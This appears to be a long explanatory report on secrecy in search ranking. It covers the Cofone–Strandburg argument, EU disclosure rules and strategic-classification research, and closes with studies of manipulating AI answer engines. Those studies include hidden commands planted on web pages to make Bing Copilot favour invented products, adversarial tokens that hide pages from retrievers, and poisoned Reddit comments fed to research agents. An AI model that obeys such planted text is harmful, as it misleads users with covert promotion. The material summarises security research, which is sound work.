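That doesn't make every such claim true. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers also have selfish reasons for secrecy. In a principal-agent problem, an agent is supposed to act for a principal but pursues private interests that the principal can't easily observe. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and public bodies and many companies as its agents. Secrecy may stop applicants from cheating, but it can also hide bias, carelessness or a decision to save money in ways that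 harm the public.

One of their examples is Amazon's experimental system for screening job applications, which systematically put women at a disadvantage. Another example comes from Google's advertising business. According to Public Knowledge's account of the court's findings, Google used "pricing knobs" to raise the price of text ads by 5% to 15% at a time, and designed the increases so that advertisers would blame normal fluctuations in the auctions. This secrecy worked against Google's own customers, who weren't trying to manipulate anything.

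A search company might object that it is not the public's agent and owes site owners nothing. This objection has some force for a small search engine with many rivals, but less for Google, because site owners who dislike Google's decisions can't reach most searchers any other way.

Cofone and Strandburg propose that a decision-maker first disclose how often its system makes each kind of mistake and which groups suffer most from them. This information is nearly useless for gaming. If the pattern looks suspicious, the law would require more disclosure unless the decision-maker could show that it was unnecessary. They also want disclosure to depend on the audience, because a competitor, a person affected by a decision and a member of the public need different information. They accept that gaming and the exposure of trade secrets cause real harm, but they don't want the company that benefits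 from secrecy to decide what to disclose.

### One demotion and three audiences

Suppose a search engine demotes every site with a spam score above 0.6. A small bicycle repair shop scores 0.64 because a marketing agency bought links for it, and disappears from the first page of results. Under a scheme like Cofone and Strandburg's, the disclosures might look like this:

| Audience | What it receives | What stays hidden from it |
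|---|---|---|
| The public | Error rates for small and large sites, and the outcome of appeals | Individual scores, weights and thresholds |
| The site's owner | Notice of the demotion, the reason ("bought links"), a few examples and a way to appeal | The exact score and the threshold |
| The regulator | Code, weights, thresholds and a sample of scores, in confidence | Nothing it needs for the investigation |

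To measure the error rates, independent raters could pick 1,000 honest small sites and 1,000 honest large ones. Suppose the engine has wrongly demoted 30 of the small sites (3%) and 3 of the large ones (0.3%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about one percentage point in samples this size, so the company would need to explain the difference. A spammer who reads the figures learns that small sites are at greater risk, but not which signal to change.

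There may be an innocent explanation, such as small sites sharing servers with spammers more often. Or the company might have put less work into avoiding mistakes about sites that don't buy advertising. The regulator can look at the code and the scores to find out which.

The owner of the repair shop would like to see the exact score in the notice, but a spammer could use it to work out how many bought links a site can keep. If removing ten links lowers the score from 0.64 to 0.62, each link adds 0.002, and removing another ten brings the site down to the threshold of 0.60. An owner who knows only the reason for the notice may remove more links than necessary, which is a small loss if the links were bought anyway.

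In the US case, the Technical Committee comes closest to the regulator. Its members may examine Google's source code and algorithms in confidence, and they can't make public statements about their work. But their job is to check whether Google obeys the judgment, not whether it treats a repair shop fairly. The arrangement for ad auctions is closer to the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg propose. Google must report certain auction changes to the committee and the plaintiffs. For each change, it must either disclose it publicly without revealing trade secrets or explain why no public disclosure is necessary.

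Competitors are a fourth audience, and under the judgment they receive the score that this example withholds from the site's owner. Some of them run websites, so they could look up Google's scores for their own pages. The licence allows them to use the scores only to serve users, but that rule may be hard to enforce because a company can edit its pages without saying why.

### Europe's rules on ranking

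European Union law already divides disclosure by audience to some extent. Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, adopted in 2019, requires search engines to publish in plain language the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. They don't have to disclose their algorithms or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

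Reid's statement seems to fall short of that standard, because she described what spammers could do after a breach that might never happen. To show reasonable certainty, a company would need evidence that manipulation would follow, such as measurements of how long the scores remain useful. But the standard matters less than it appears to, because the separate exception for algorithms doesn't require proof of harm.

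The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, adds two rules. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. This rule is aimed at services such as X's feed, and the Act treats search engines as a separate category. Article 40 lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance from the largest platforms and search engines, and ask these companies to explain how their algorithms work and how they test them. Approved researchers can also request data to study risks to society.

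A company can object to a researcher's request if access would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data. This is close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend. A search engine could, for example, offer researchers error rates instead of individual spam scores.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation, arguing that newer laws largely cover the same ground. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the repeal. The proposal leaves Articles 27 and 40 of the Digital Services Act unchanged, but it would remove the regulation's Article 5, which of the three most clearly obliges search engines to describe their ranking to the public. The owner of the repair shop would then lose a legal right to a general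 explanation, though regulators and approved researchers would keep their access to Google's data.

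## Loan applicants facing a published or a hidden rule

Elizabeth Reid's claim that fighting spam depends on obscurity is partly about how people respond to rules they can't see. Computer scientists have tried to work out mathematically when hiding a rule leads to better decisions. Their standard example is a loan application, because the lender only has to say yes or no.

### A game in two moves

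*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of a school that might admit pupils based on how many books their parents own, since children of parents with many books tend to do well. Parents who know the rule can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their data in response to the rule. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". With a lender as the Jury and the applicants as the Contestant, the game has two moves:

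1. The lender publishes a rule f, which turns an applicant's data x into +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse).
2. The applicant may change x to some other data y, at a cost of c(x, y), and picks the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible.

Going from refusal to approval raises f by 2, so an applicant changes their data only if the change costs less than 2. The lender wants its decisions to match a true classification h, which depends on the applicant's original data. In this model, changing the data doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

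The lender knows what it costs applicants to change their data, so it can predict how they will respond to any rule before it commits to one. Hardt and colleagues found a fast method of learning a nearly optimal rule when the costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of data has a number attached and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist.

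They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some changes would hurt a spammer a lot. For example, a message meant to spread a link to malicious software is useless without the link. Their method did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of how much changes would hurt spammers were partly wrong. However, they modelled the spammers' responses and didn't observe real spammers adapting.

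Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from past decisions. But they leave open the possibility that sometimes a lender can't classify people well without secrecy.

### A cutoff of 70

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those whose original score is at least 60 will repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points, perhaps by opening and closing credit cards. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, everybody who starts at 50 or more gets a loan. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, only those who start at 60 or more can reach it, so the lender gets every decision right.

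Now suppose the lender hides the cutoff of 70 and applicants believe it is 65. Those who start between 55 and 65 raise their scores only to 65, and those who start between 65 and 70 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The lender therefore refuses every qualified applicant who started between 60 and 70.

Hiding the rule can also help. A hidden cutoff of 60 works perfectly if no applicants adjust, but if they aim at 62, those who start between 52 and 60 get loans they can't repay.

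The table shows the number of mistakes for 1,000 applicants spread evenly over the scale, so that each ten-point band contains 100 people.

| True cutoff | What applicants believe | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 (published) | 0 |
| 70 | 69 | 100 qualified people refused |
| 70 | 65 | 100 qualified people refused |
| 70 | 75 | 50 qualified people refused |
| 60 | 60 (published) | 100 unqualified people approved |
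| 60 | Nothing, so nobody adjusts | 0 |
| 60 | 62 | 80 unqualified people approved |
| 60 | 58 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 70, guessing one point too low does as much damage as guessing five points too low, because an applicant who stops at 69 still fails. Guessing too high does less damage, because applicants who believe the cutoff is 75 will overshoot 70 if they can, and the lender loses only those who started between 60 and 65 and gave up.

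If a lender discovers that applicants are aiming at 62, it can't fully repair the hidden cutoff. Everybody who started between 52 and 62 now has the same score, so the score no longer separates the 20 qualified people in that group from the 80 unqualified ones. Moving the cutoff to just above 62 would refuse all 100, which is better than approving them all but worse than publishing a cutoff of 70.

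The table leaves out the extra effort that the published cutoff requires from qualified applicants. The 100 qualified people between 60 and 70 must raise their scores by five points on average just to show that they are qualified. With a hidden cutoff of 60 and no adjustment, they would not have had to raise their scores at all.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure how much accuracy a lender loses by hiding its rule. Their applicants don't see f. They see some other people's data and the lender's decisions, and use these to learn an estimate g. They then change their data as if g were the real rule. If Δ_g(x) is the data that an applicant submits after responding to g, the lender's error is

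err(f, g) = probability that h(x) ≠ f(Δ_g(x))

and the price of opacity is

err(f, g) − err(f, f).

The second term is the error if the lender publishes f. For a cutoff of 70 that applicants believe is 65, the price is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10. For a cutoff of 60 that they believe is 62, it is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, so hiding that rule improves accuracy slightly. The lender would do better still by publishing a cutoff of 70, but the definition leaves out this option because it only compares hiding and publishing the same rule.

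Some applicants get a different decision depending on whether the lender hides the rule. Ghalme and colleagues proved that all of them would get a loan if the lender published the rule and would not get one if it hid it. Some of these refusals are mistakes and others correct mistakes, because they stop unqualified people from gaming their way in. The number of corrections can't exceed the number of mistakes under the published rule. The price of opacity must therefore be positive whenever

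share of applicants whose decision changes > 2 × err(f, f).

If the published rule gets 3% of decisions wrong and hiding it changes 10% of decisions, at most three of those ten percentage points can be corrections. The other seven or more are new mistakes, so hiding the rule raises the error rate by at least four points. Secrecy can therefore do little to improve a published rule that is already accurate, and it could make the lender's decisions much worse.

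### Simulated borrowers

Ghalme and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. Scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, everyone at 0 or above was qualified, and anyone could raise their score by up to 2. They simulated 5,000 people and used 4,000 to train the lender's rule with Hardt and colleagues' method. Each of the other 1,000 estimated the rule from a separate sample of 4 to 4,096 decisions.

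With the smallest samples, the price of opacity was about 0.5, the highest possible value, because hiding the rule can hurt only qualified people, who made up half the population. It fell to about 0.3 with around 100 examples and then stopped falling, although the applicants' estimates were already very accurate with about 30. The cutoff example shows how the price can stay high even when estimates are accurate. The best published cutoff is 2, and nearly 48% of the population lies between 0 and 2. Anyone in that range who aims even slightly too low fails.

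The second test used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The lender used six features, including available credit, the size of the loan and the number of credit inquiries. Without gaming, a simple classifier was right 84% of the time, and the method of Hardt and colleagues was nearly as accurate when applicants knew the rule. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had few examples and by about four when they had 4,096.

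When applicants had few examples from which to infer the hidden rule, roughly half of the qualified ones lost a loan they would have got under the published rule. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to model what people could learn from their friends and friends of friends. One user would have got a loan without changing anything. All but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her data and lost the loan. Secrecy was worst for people with few contacts.

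These figures are weaker evidence about real lending than the size of the data set suggests. The loan requests were real, but the changes to them were simulated. "Qualified" meant that Prosper had given the request a credit grade of B or better, not that the borrower repaid. Prosper's applicants may also have been more cautious, or better advised, than the simulated ones.

The lender in these tests is also rather naive, because it hides its rule but designs it as if everyone knew it. For example, it might set a cutoff of 70 without telling applicants that they need to reach it. Ghalme and colleagues call this an "optimistic" firm. They also showed that a firm could learn a suitable rule if it knew how applicants would estimate the hidden one, but hiding the rule makes those estimates harder to predict.

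### When a published rule improves the applicants

So far, changing the data has only made applicants look better. But a borrower who pays off a debt to get a better score may really become safer to lend to. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies this possibility in the case of a firm that hires workers.

In the model, a firm can't see whether a worker has high or low talent, but it can see two features. One is causal, such as education, which makes any worker more productive and is easier for talented workers to acquire. The other is only correlated with talent. An example might be wearing glasses, which anyone can buy for almost nothing. If the firm hides its rule, workers know that education counts but can't guess that glasses do. If it publishes the rule, everybody wears glasses and the firm learns nothing from them.

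An invented example with 100 applicants, half of them talented, shows why the firm may still want to publish its rule. The wage is 10. A talented worker produces 16, an untalented one produces nothing, and education adds 5 to either worker's output. Education costs a talented worker 4 and an untalented one 12. Eighty percent of the talented applicants and 20% of the untalented ones wear glasses.

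| | Hidden rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an education | Nobody | The 50 talented workers |
| Whom the firm hires | 40 talented and 10 untalented workers with glasses | The 50 talented workers |
| Output | 640 | 1,050 |
| Wages | 500 | 500 |
| Profit | 140 | 550 |

Under the hidden rule, talented workers have an 80% chance of getting the job without studying, so they don't study. Publishing the rule removes that advantage, and they have to study to stand out. Untalented workers won't study, because the burden of studying (12) is greater than the value of the job (10).

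But publishing the rule leaves the talented workers worse off. Their average gain falls from 8 to 10 − 4 = 6. Wang and colleagues found that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, the workers would rather it didn't.

The result depends on the cost of education. If education costs both groups more than the wage, nobody studies, whether the rule is published or hidden. Publishing the rule then only makes the glasses useless, and the firm in this example would hire nobody and earn nothing. If education costs talented workers less than 2, they study even when the rule is hidden, and the firm earns the same either way.

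The model has one employer, a fixed wage and workers who act separately. It also assumes that workers never guess the second feature, which makes secrecy look more effective than it probably is. A lender could use the same idea by telling applicants that paying off debt counts, if doing so makes them more likely to repay.

### Lotteries and blurred scores

A lender can also publish a rule that includes a lottery. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which half of the applicants are qualified and score 2, and the other half are unqualified and score 1. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. The maximum score is 2, so the lender can't set a higher cutoff. With a cutoff of 2, every unqualified applicant raises their score to 2, so the lender approves everyone and gets half of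 its decisions wrong. No other rule without a lottery makes fewer errors.

Suppose the lender instead approves everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1. Cheating now raises an applicant's chance of approval by 0.5 and costs 0.5, so it isn't worth it. The lender gets 75% of its decisions right.

Braverman and Garg also count the effort that qualified people waste, and define efficiency as accuracy minus that effort. They prove that some rule always achieves the highest possible efficiency while giving nobody a reason to change their data. The proof assumes that there is a single feature, that moving to a less qualified score takes no effort, and that moving up in several steps takes no less effort than moving up all at once.

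In the example with the cutoff of 70, suppose approval is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.1. A lottery could give applicants no chance at 55, a 50% chance at 60 and certain approval at 65. Each extra point then adds 0.1 to the chance of approval and costs 0.1, so applicants gain nothing by raising their scores, and nobody does. The lender makes about 25 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, for an efficiency of 0.975. With the published cutoff of 70, the lender makes no mistakes, but 100 qualified applicants spend an average of 0.5 each on raising their scores, so efficiency is 0.95.

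The lottery is more like a cipher with a key than an ordinary hidden formula is, because the odds are public, only the individual draw is secret, and the lender can make a new draw for each decision.

But the lender has to keep its promise. Once applicants submit their true scores, the lender could do better by dropping the lottery and applying a cutoff of 60. Braverman and Garg proved that a lender faces this temptation whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule. The law may also require a lender to treat identical applicants the same way.

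They suggest adding noise to the data instead. If people who would have scored 1 show up as 2 half the time, a fixed cutoff of 2 again gives 75% accuracy, and the lender can't cheat because it never sees the clean scores. Noise can also make decisions fairer. In their examples, two groups are equally qualified, but one can game the rule more easily. A single cutoff is less accurate for the smaller group, whether it finds gaming easier or harder, because the lender fits the cutoff to the larger group. With enough noise, neither group has a reason to game, and the rule is equally accurate for both. These results are for particular distributions of scores and don't guarantee that noise helps in general.

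Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the argument to any number of features. The best lottery over rules is never worse than the best fixed rule, because a lottery can put all its weight on that rule. They claim that the lottery is strictly better when the best fixed rule makes some mistakes and there are two equally good rules that applicants can't game in the same way.

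The proof of the second claim seems to need a further assumption, that the response best for applicants is also the one that causes the lender the most mistakes. That makes sense if everyone who responds is a cheat. In the cutoff example, however, qualified people must also respond, and the lender makes more mistakes when those people aim at the wrong target. The claim is therefore more convincing for spam than for loans.

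### Rules that are partly known

A lender can partially disclose its rule by publishing a set of possible rules and keeping secret which one it will use. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study this approach in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*. They assume applicants are cautious and change their data only if they can satisfy every rule in the set.

Suppose the lender announces that the cutoff is between 60 and 70, when it is really 60. Cautious applicants aim at 70. Those who started below 60 can't reach it and stay where they are, so every decision is right. If the range were so wide that nobody could be sure of passing, nobody would move. The lender would still get every decision right, and no effort would be wasted. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that hiding only the cutoff can reduce gaming in this way but can't make the lender more accurate than it would be if nobody gamed.

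Hiding which features count can be more effective. A lender might say it will judge either income or credit history, without revealing which. Applicants strong in only one must then improve the other, which may cost too much, while those strong in both needn't do anything.

In a test on artificial data, a rule that didn't account for gaming was right 62.9% of the time once people responded, and the best published rule that Hikri and Rosenfeld trained was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. The researchers had generated the correct answers from three simple rules, so the data suited the method unusually well. In another test on artificial data, the average burden on qualified people of making sure they passed fell at first as the lender announced more possible rules, then rose somewhat.

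These results differ from those of Ghalme and colleagues largely because the applicants respond differently to uncertainty. Ghalme's applicants trust a single estimate and may stop at 65, whereas Hikri and Rosenfeld's prepare for the worst and go to 70. In a 2024 model by Cohen and colleagues, summarised in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), applicants instead weigh the probability of each possible rule. The decision-maker can then release just enough information for qualified people to pass without telling the others how to game the system. To do this, it needs to know what applicants already believe.

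Applicants may also know last year's rule but not this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a lender that sees one applicant at a time and learns from its mistakes. Each applicant responds to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the next one, so a γ near 1 means a long memory.

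Shao and colleagues compare the largest number of mistakes that the lender might make before it has learned a perfect rule. Leaving aside smaller terms, their method for a hidden rule can make up to

k / (1 − γ)

times as many mistakes as the best method for a published one. Here k is the largest number of different applicants who could make their data look the same. If k is 20 and γ is 0.9, the factor is 200. They also proved that a lender can't always avoid the effect of k or of γ, although each proof applies to different circumstances.

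These are worst cases, and a typical lender might do much better. The model also assumes that a perfect rule exists, that the lender learns the right answer after every decision, and that the lender doesn't use lotteries. If the lender found the perfect rule and kept using it, applicants would eventually learn it. A search engine that changes its ranking several times a day may never keep one rule long enough for that to happen.

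### From loans to web pages

Some of these assumptions suit web ranking quite well. Site owners change their pages when the benefit outweighs the effort and expense, and they learn from old rules and other people's results. Some signals are also harder for spammers to fake than others. But a search engine rarely finds out for certain whether a page deserved its place, and none of these models includes accounts that work together or a limited number of ranking places.

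A lender can approve every applicant who scores above 70, but only ten pages can be in a search engine's top ten. If every page can gain ten points and every owner makes the effort, the order doesn't change. An honest page that rises from 64 to 74 still beats a spam page that rises from 58 to 68. In that case, publishing the formula leads owners to waste effort but doesn't make the results worse.

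The order does change if spammers are better at gaming the formula. If the spam page can gain 15 points and the honest page only 5, the spam page wins by 73 to 69. Hiding the formula helps in this case only if it reduces the spammer's gain by more than the honest owner's. If the spammer works out the formula and the honest owner doesn't, the spam page wins by more, 73 to 64.

Repeated attempts make that outcome more likely. The applicants in Ghalme's paper learn from random examples, but a spammer can choose what to test. If examples are spread evenly across a scale, ten tests that each halve the remaining range locate a cutoff about as precisely as 2,000 random examples. Borrowers can reapply too, but Prosper's data included the number of credit inquiries, so a lender can count repeated applications against them, while a spammer can start again with a new site.

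Repeated attempts also weaken lotteries. In Braverman and Garg's example, an unqualified applicant has a 50% chance of approval. At those odds, a spammer who submits five pages, each with its own draw, has a 97% chance of getting at least one through. To prevent this, the search engine would have to give similar pages the same draw, much as Grundman proposed giving identical listings the same noise in their spam scores.

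Accounts that work together can pool their tests, and they can also defeat a lottery between two rules. Geary and Gouk's deterrent relies on an applicant being unable to game both rules at once, but two colluding sites can game one each. They can also link to each other or report a rival, whereas a loan applicant usually can't change anyone else's score.

Website owners also seem less likely to respond cautiously to uncertainty than Hikri and Rosenfeld's applicants, who do nothing unless they are sure to pass. A spammer with hundreds of low-cost pages loses little if most of them fail, while the owner of a single shop may behave much more like a cautious borrower. Telling both of them only a range could therefore discourage the shop owner and leave the spammer's plans unchanged.

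Wang and colleagues' argument for publishing applies best to signals that improve a page whatever the owner's motives, such as loading speed. If owners can't rely on a hidden signal that happens to favour them, they have more reason to make their pages faster. But the search engine gains much less if spammers can speed up their pages just as easily, because speed then no longer separates good pages from bad ones and users get spam that loads quickly.

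## Experiments that steer AI answers from outside

A lender in these models sees only an applicant's data, but an answer engine also reads what site owners write and may repeat it to users. Anyone who wants to manipulate its answers must get the engine to retrieve a page and then to use the page's claims. Secret ranking logic mainly makes the first step harder. Since 2023, researchers, journalists and marketing companies have tested how well outsiders can do each.

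### From a question to a written answer

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, described a typical answer engine, using a design close to that of Microsoft's BingChat. Such an engine works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the question into several simpler searches. A request for a family tent might become one search for large tents, another for waterproof fabrics and a third for prices.
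2. A search engine runs these searches and returns a ranked list of pages for each.
3. The engine decides which text to pass on. It may use whole pages or only the short snippets that appear in search results, and it may summarise them or keep only the passages that best match the question.
4. A language model writes an answer from this text and cites some of the pages.

Deep-research agents repeat the first three steps many times before writing a long report.

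| Step | What the operator usually hides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Writing searches | The model's instructions and most of the searches | Some of the searches, if the engine displays them |
| Retrieving pages | The ranking formula and the full list of pages | The results of similar searches on a public search engine |
| Selecting text | The rules for cutting and discarding text | The pages that the answer cites, but not those it leaves out |
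| Writing the answer | The model's weights and instructions | The answer, as often as the outsider cares to ask |

Let E mean that the engine retrieves the manipulated text, and M that the answer mentions the manipulator's product. If the product never appears in any other way, then

P(M) = P(E) × P(M given E)

If an engine retrieves a page for 2% of relevant questions, and the page gets its product into half of the resulting answers, it reaches 1% of users. The search engine's ranking formula largely determines how often the engine retrieves the page. How often the product then appears in answers depends on how the engine selects text and on the language model. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most research in this field keeps the retrieved pages fixed, so it measures only what happens after retrieval.

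### Rewriting pages that the engine already reads

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for changing web content so that answer engines cite or recommend it more often. For their main test, they built a simple engine that took the top five Google results for a question and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. For each of about 1,000 test questions, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and compared the engine's answers before and after the rewrite.

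The researchers measured a page's visibility by the number of words in the sentences that cited it, giving more weight to earlier sentences. They multiplied each sentence's word count by e^(−p/n), where p is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences in the answer. In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about twice as much as the last if both are the same length.

| Change to the page | Visibility score | Difference |
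|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | – |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | +28% |
| Added citations | 24.6 | +27% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Repeated keywords | 17.7 | −8% |

On Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, adding quotations raised visibility by about 21%, and repeating keywords lowered it by 9%. Aggarwal and colleagues couldn't see inside Perplexity, but the pattern was still similar. The gain from quotations was about half as large.

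Keyword repetition, which web spammers have long used, probably failed because a language model doesn't rate a source by counting matching words. But the engine had already retrieved the page, so the test couldn't measure whether keywords help a page get retrieved.

The gains also came partly at the expense of other pages, because the shares in an answer add up to 100%. When all five pages added citations, the page that Google ranked fifth more than doubled its visibility and the top page lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcome this because it could help small sites compete with large ones. It could equally help bad sites, because the visibility score doesn't measure whether a statistic is true. One of the paper's examples adds a statistic about a 70% increase in "robotic involvement" to a page about robots and work.

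### Text that addresses the model

A page can also contain commands for the language model. Models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from commands in the text they retrieve, and human visitors can't see a command written in tiny white letters on a white background.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, call any text that makes a model favour one product over its competitors a "preference manipulation attack". They created 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, and planted such text on some of them. Then they asked Bing Copilot to choose between an invented camera and real ones from Nikon or Fujifilm. Without the planted text, it recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time. With it, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. (Copilot could recommend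 more than one camera in an answer.)

Explicit commands worked best, but greeting the model and praising the product was sometimes enough. When the planted claim closely matched the wording of the user's request, the attacker's camera was the only one in 36% of answers, compared with at most 9% otherwise. A seller can exploit this just by guessing how customers phrase their questions.

Text on one page could also promote another. Nestaas and colleagues invented a newspaper and planted text on an unrelated page to make Bing cite only that newspaper. This succeeded at most 25% of the time, while text on the promoted page succeeded at least 95% of the time. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page with the planted text, so a user could not have traced the manipulation. The method worked best when the page with the planted text came last in the model's input, whereas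 ordinary SEO is meant to get a page to the top of the results.

The main weakness of these tests is that the invented pages ranked too low to appear for an ordinary question about cameras, so the researchers named their own web domain in the question, which a real shopper wouldn't do. In one test that avoided this problem, the researchers planted a claim on their laboratory's GitHub page, which was already among the top five results for the laboratory's web address, and asked about the laboratory. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim that this page was the most reliable source, and Bing was affected too.

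Attacks also lose much of their value when competitors use them. With four rival products, each seller usually did better by attacking than by not attacking, but when attacks were widespread, all of them got fewer recommendations than if nobody had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages tried to influence it. Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported their results in March 2024, so the exact success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

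### Amazon listings and five language models

Sellers might not need hidden commands if a better-written product description works just as well. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *E-GEO* on shopping questions from Reddit. The study's conclusions changed considerably between its first version and its current one.

Search Engine Journal's *How Much Can We Influence AI Responses?* describes the first version, which had over 7,000 questions and 50,000 Amazon listings. GPT-4o acted as the shopping assistant. An automatic process kept revising the instructions for rewriting a listing until it settled on ones that produced long, persuasive descriptions with no new facts. These beat the originals about 90% of the time. A strategy developed on home goods won 88% of the time for electronics and 87% for clothing.

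The current version has 13,746 questions with ten listings each, which five models rank. The researchers also told each model to move manipulative descriptions down and list any that looked questionable. For each of 2,000 test questions, they rewrote one randomly chosen listing and counted how many places it gained.

The simplest method was a one-sentence prompt asking a chatbot to improve the description so that a language model would rank it higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rewrites raised the description by 0.57 places on average and GPT-5's raised it by 0.56, while GPT-4o-mini's lowered it by 0.36. The best combination, with Claude rewriting and Llama 4 Maverick ranking, gained 1.12 places, but the same rewrites lost 0.20 places when GPT-5 ranked them.

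Fifteen more elaborate rewriting instructions mostly backfired. When GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, eleven of them did worse than the one-sentence request. Making a description sound like an advertisement lowered its ranking by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on which model ranked it. An authoritative tone lowered the ranking by 1.4 places with GPT-5.

Bagga and colleagues then had a language model study the results of each recipe and revise it. Of the 75 combinations of recipe and ranking model, 63 improved on the original recipe, but only 40 ranked higher on average than the seller's own description. The revision process never received feedback from GPT-5 or Claude, so their results show how well a recipe works on an engine that wasn't used to develop it. The best revised recipe gained 0.11 places on GPT-5 and 0.40 on Claude.

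The researchers also tried fourteen openly manipulative methods, including fake reviews, invented awards and hidden commands. Generally, the more often a model flagged a method as questionable, the more places the listing lost. Extreme praise was flagged every time, and the listing lost 4.14 places with GPT-5. After automatic revision, the same method was flagged less than 8% of the time and the listing gained 0.52 places, but the revised instructions were to write neutral, factual text.

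Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this simple defence, the gains reflect better content rather than manipulation. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) supports this conclusion. Its method learns an engine's preferences from outside, and the resulting rewrites outperformed adversarial ones.

Their conclusion seems right for exaggeration but less certain for lies. The automatic revision started from four recipes, which did not include the ones for invented statistics or fake awards. A calm, precise but false claim about battery life might rank very well, because the ranking model receives only the text and can't test the battery.

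### Hiding a page from an unknown retriever

These experiments start after retrieval, but *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on retrieval itself, which tries to make a page disappear from the results. Someone might want to bury a bad review or a safety warning. The attacker can add a little text to the page, as a commenter or wiki editor could, but doesn't know what users will ask, which pages compete with it or which model the system uses.

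The systems they attack use a language model to turn every page and every query into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the system retrieves the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The attacker works on a substitute model at home:

1. A language model writes sample questions that the page could answer.
2. A program looks for ten tokens (words or parts of words) that, at the end of the page, move its embedding away from the closest sample question.
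3. The program changes the sample questions so that they match the altered page again.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has tokens that work against many possible questions.

In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the altered page d′ that gives the lowest value of

max over X of sim(g(d′), g(X))

Here g is the substitute model, X is any text on the page's topic, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The method can work on other models because good retrieval models all place texts on the same topic close together. A page that moves out of its topic's group in one model will often do so in others.

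Li and colleagues tested seven retrieval models on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. In the most vulnerable model, the attack cut the share of relevant pages among the top 50 results from 44.2% to 37.5%, hiding about one in seven of the relevant pages the model would otherwise have found. Five others lost one to four percentage points. The seventh, Qwen3-Embedding, hardly changed, and Li and colleagues suspect its developers had trained it to resist added text. Adding more tokens made little difference, and tokens worked less well in the middle of a page than at either end.

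Promoting a page was much harder. Li and colleagues reversed the method to make the models retrieve an unrelated page, and its chance of reaching the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. They expect even less success for a page that is already relevant, because the method moves pages into or out of a topic's group but doesn't help them rank higher within it. Sellers would therefore gain little, and even someone who wants to hide a page would usually fail. Still, the attack sometimes works without knowledge of the query or access to the model, which is a problem for an operator that relies on keeping its retrieval model secret.

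### Thirteen words on a popular page

Adding text to a page that search engines already rank highly is much easier. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this approach at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). An attacker who comments on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's high ranking without knowing why it ranks highly.

Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast subscription, through three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and the language model GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit, and the same pages appeared repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a product comparison.

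For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or company. Their software intercepted the search results and added the words before the agent read them, so the researchers posted nothing online.

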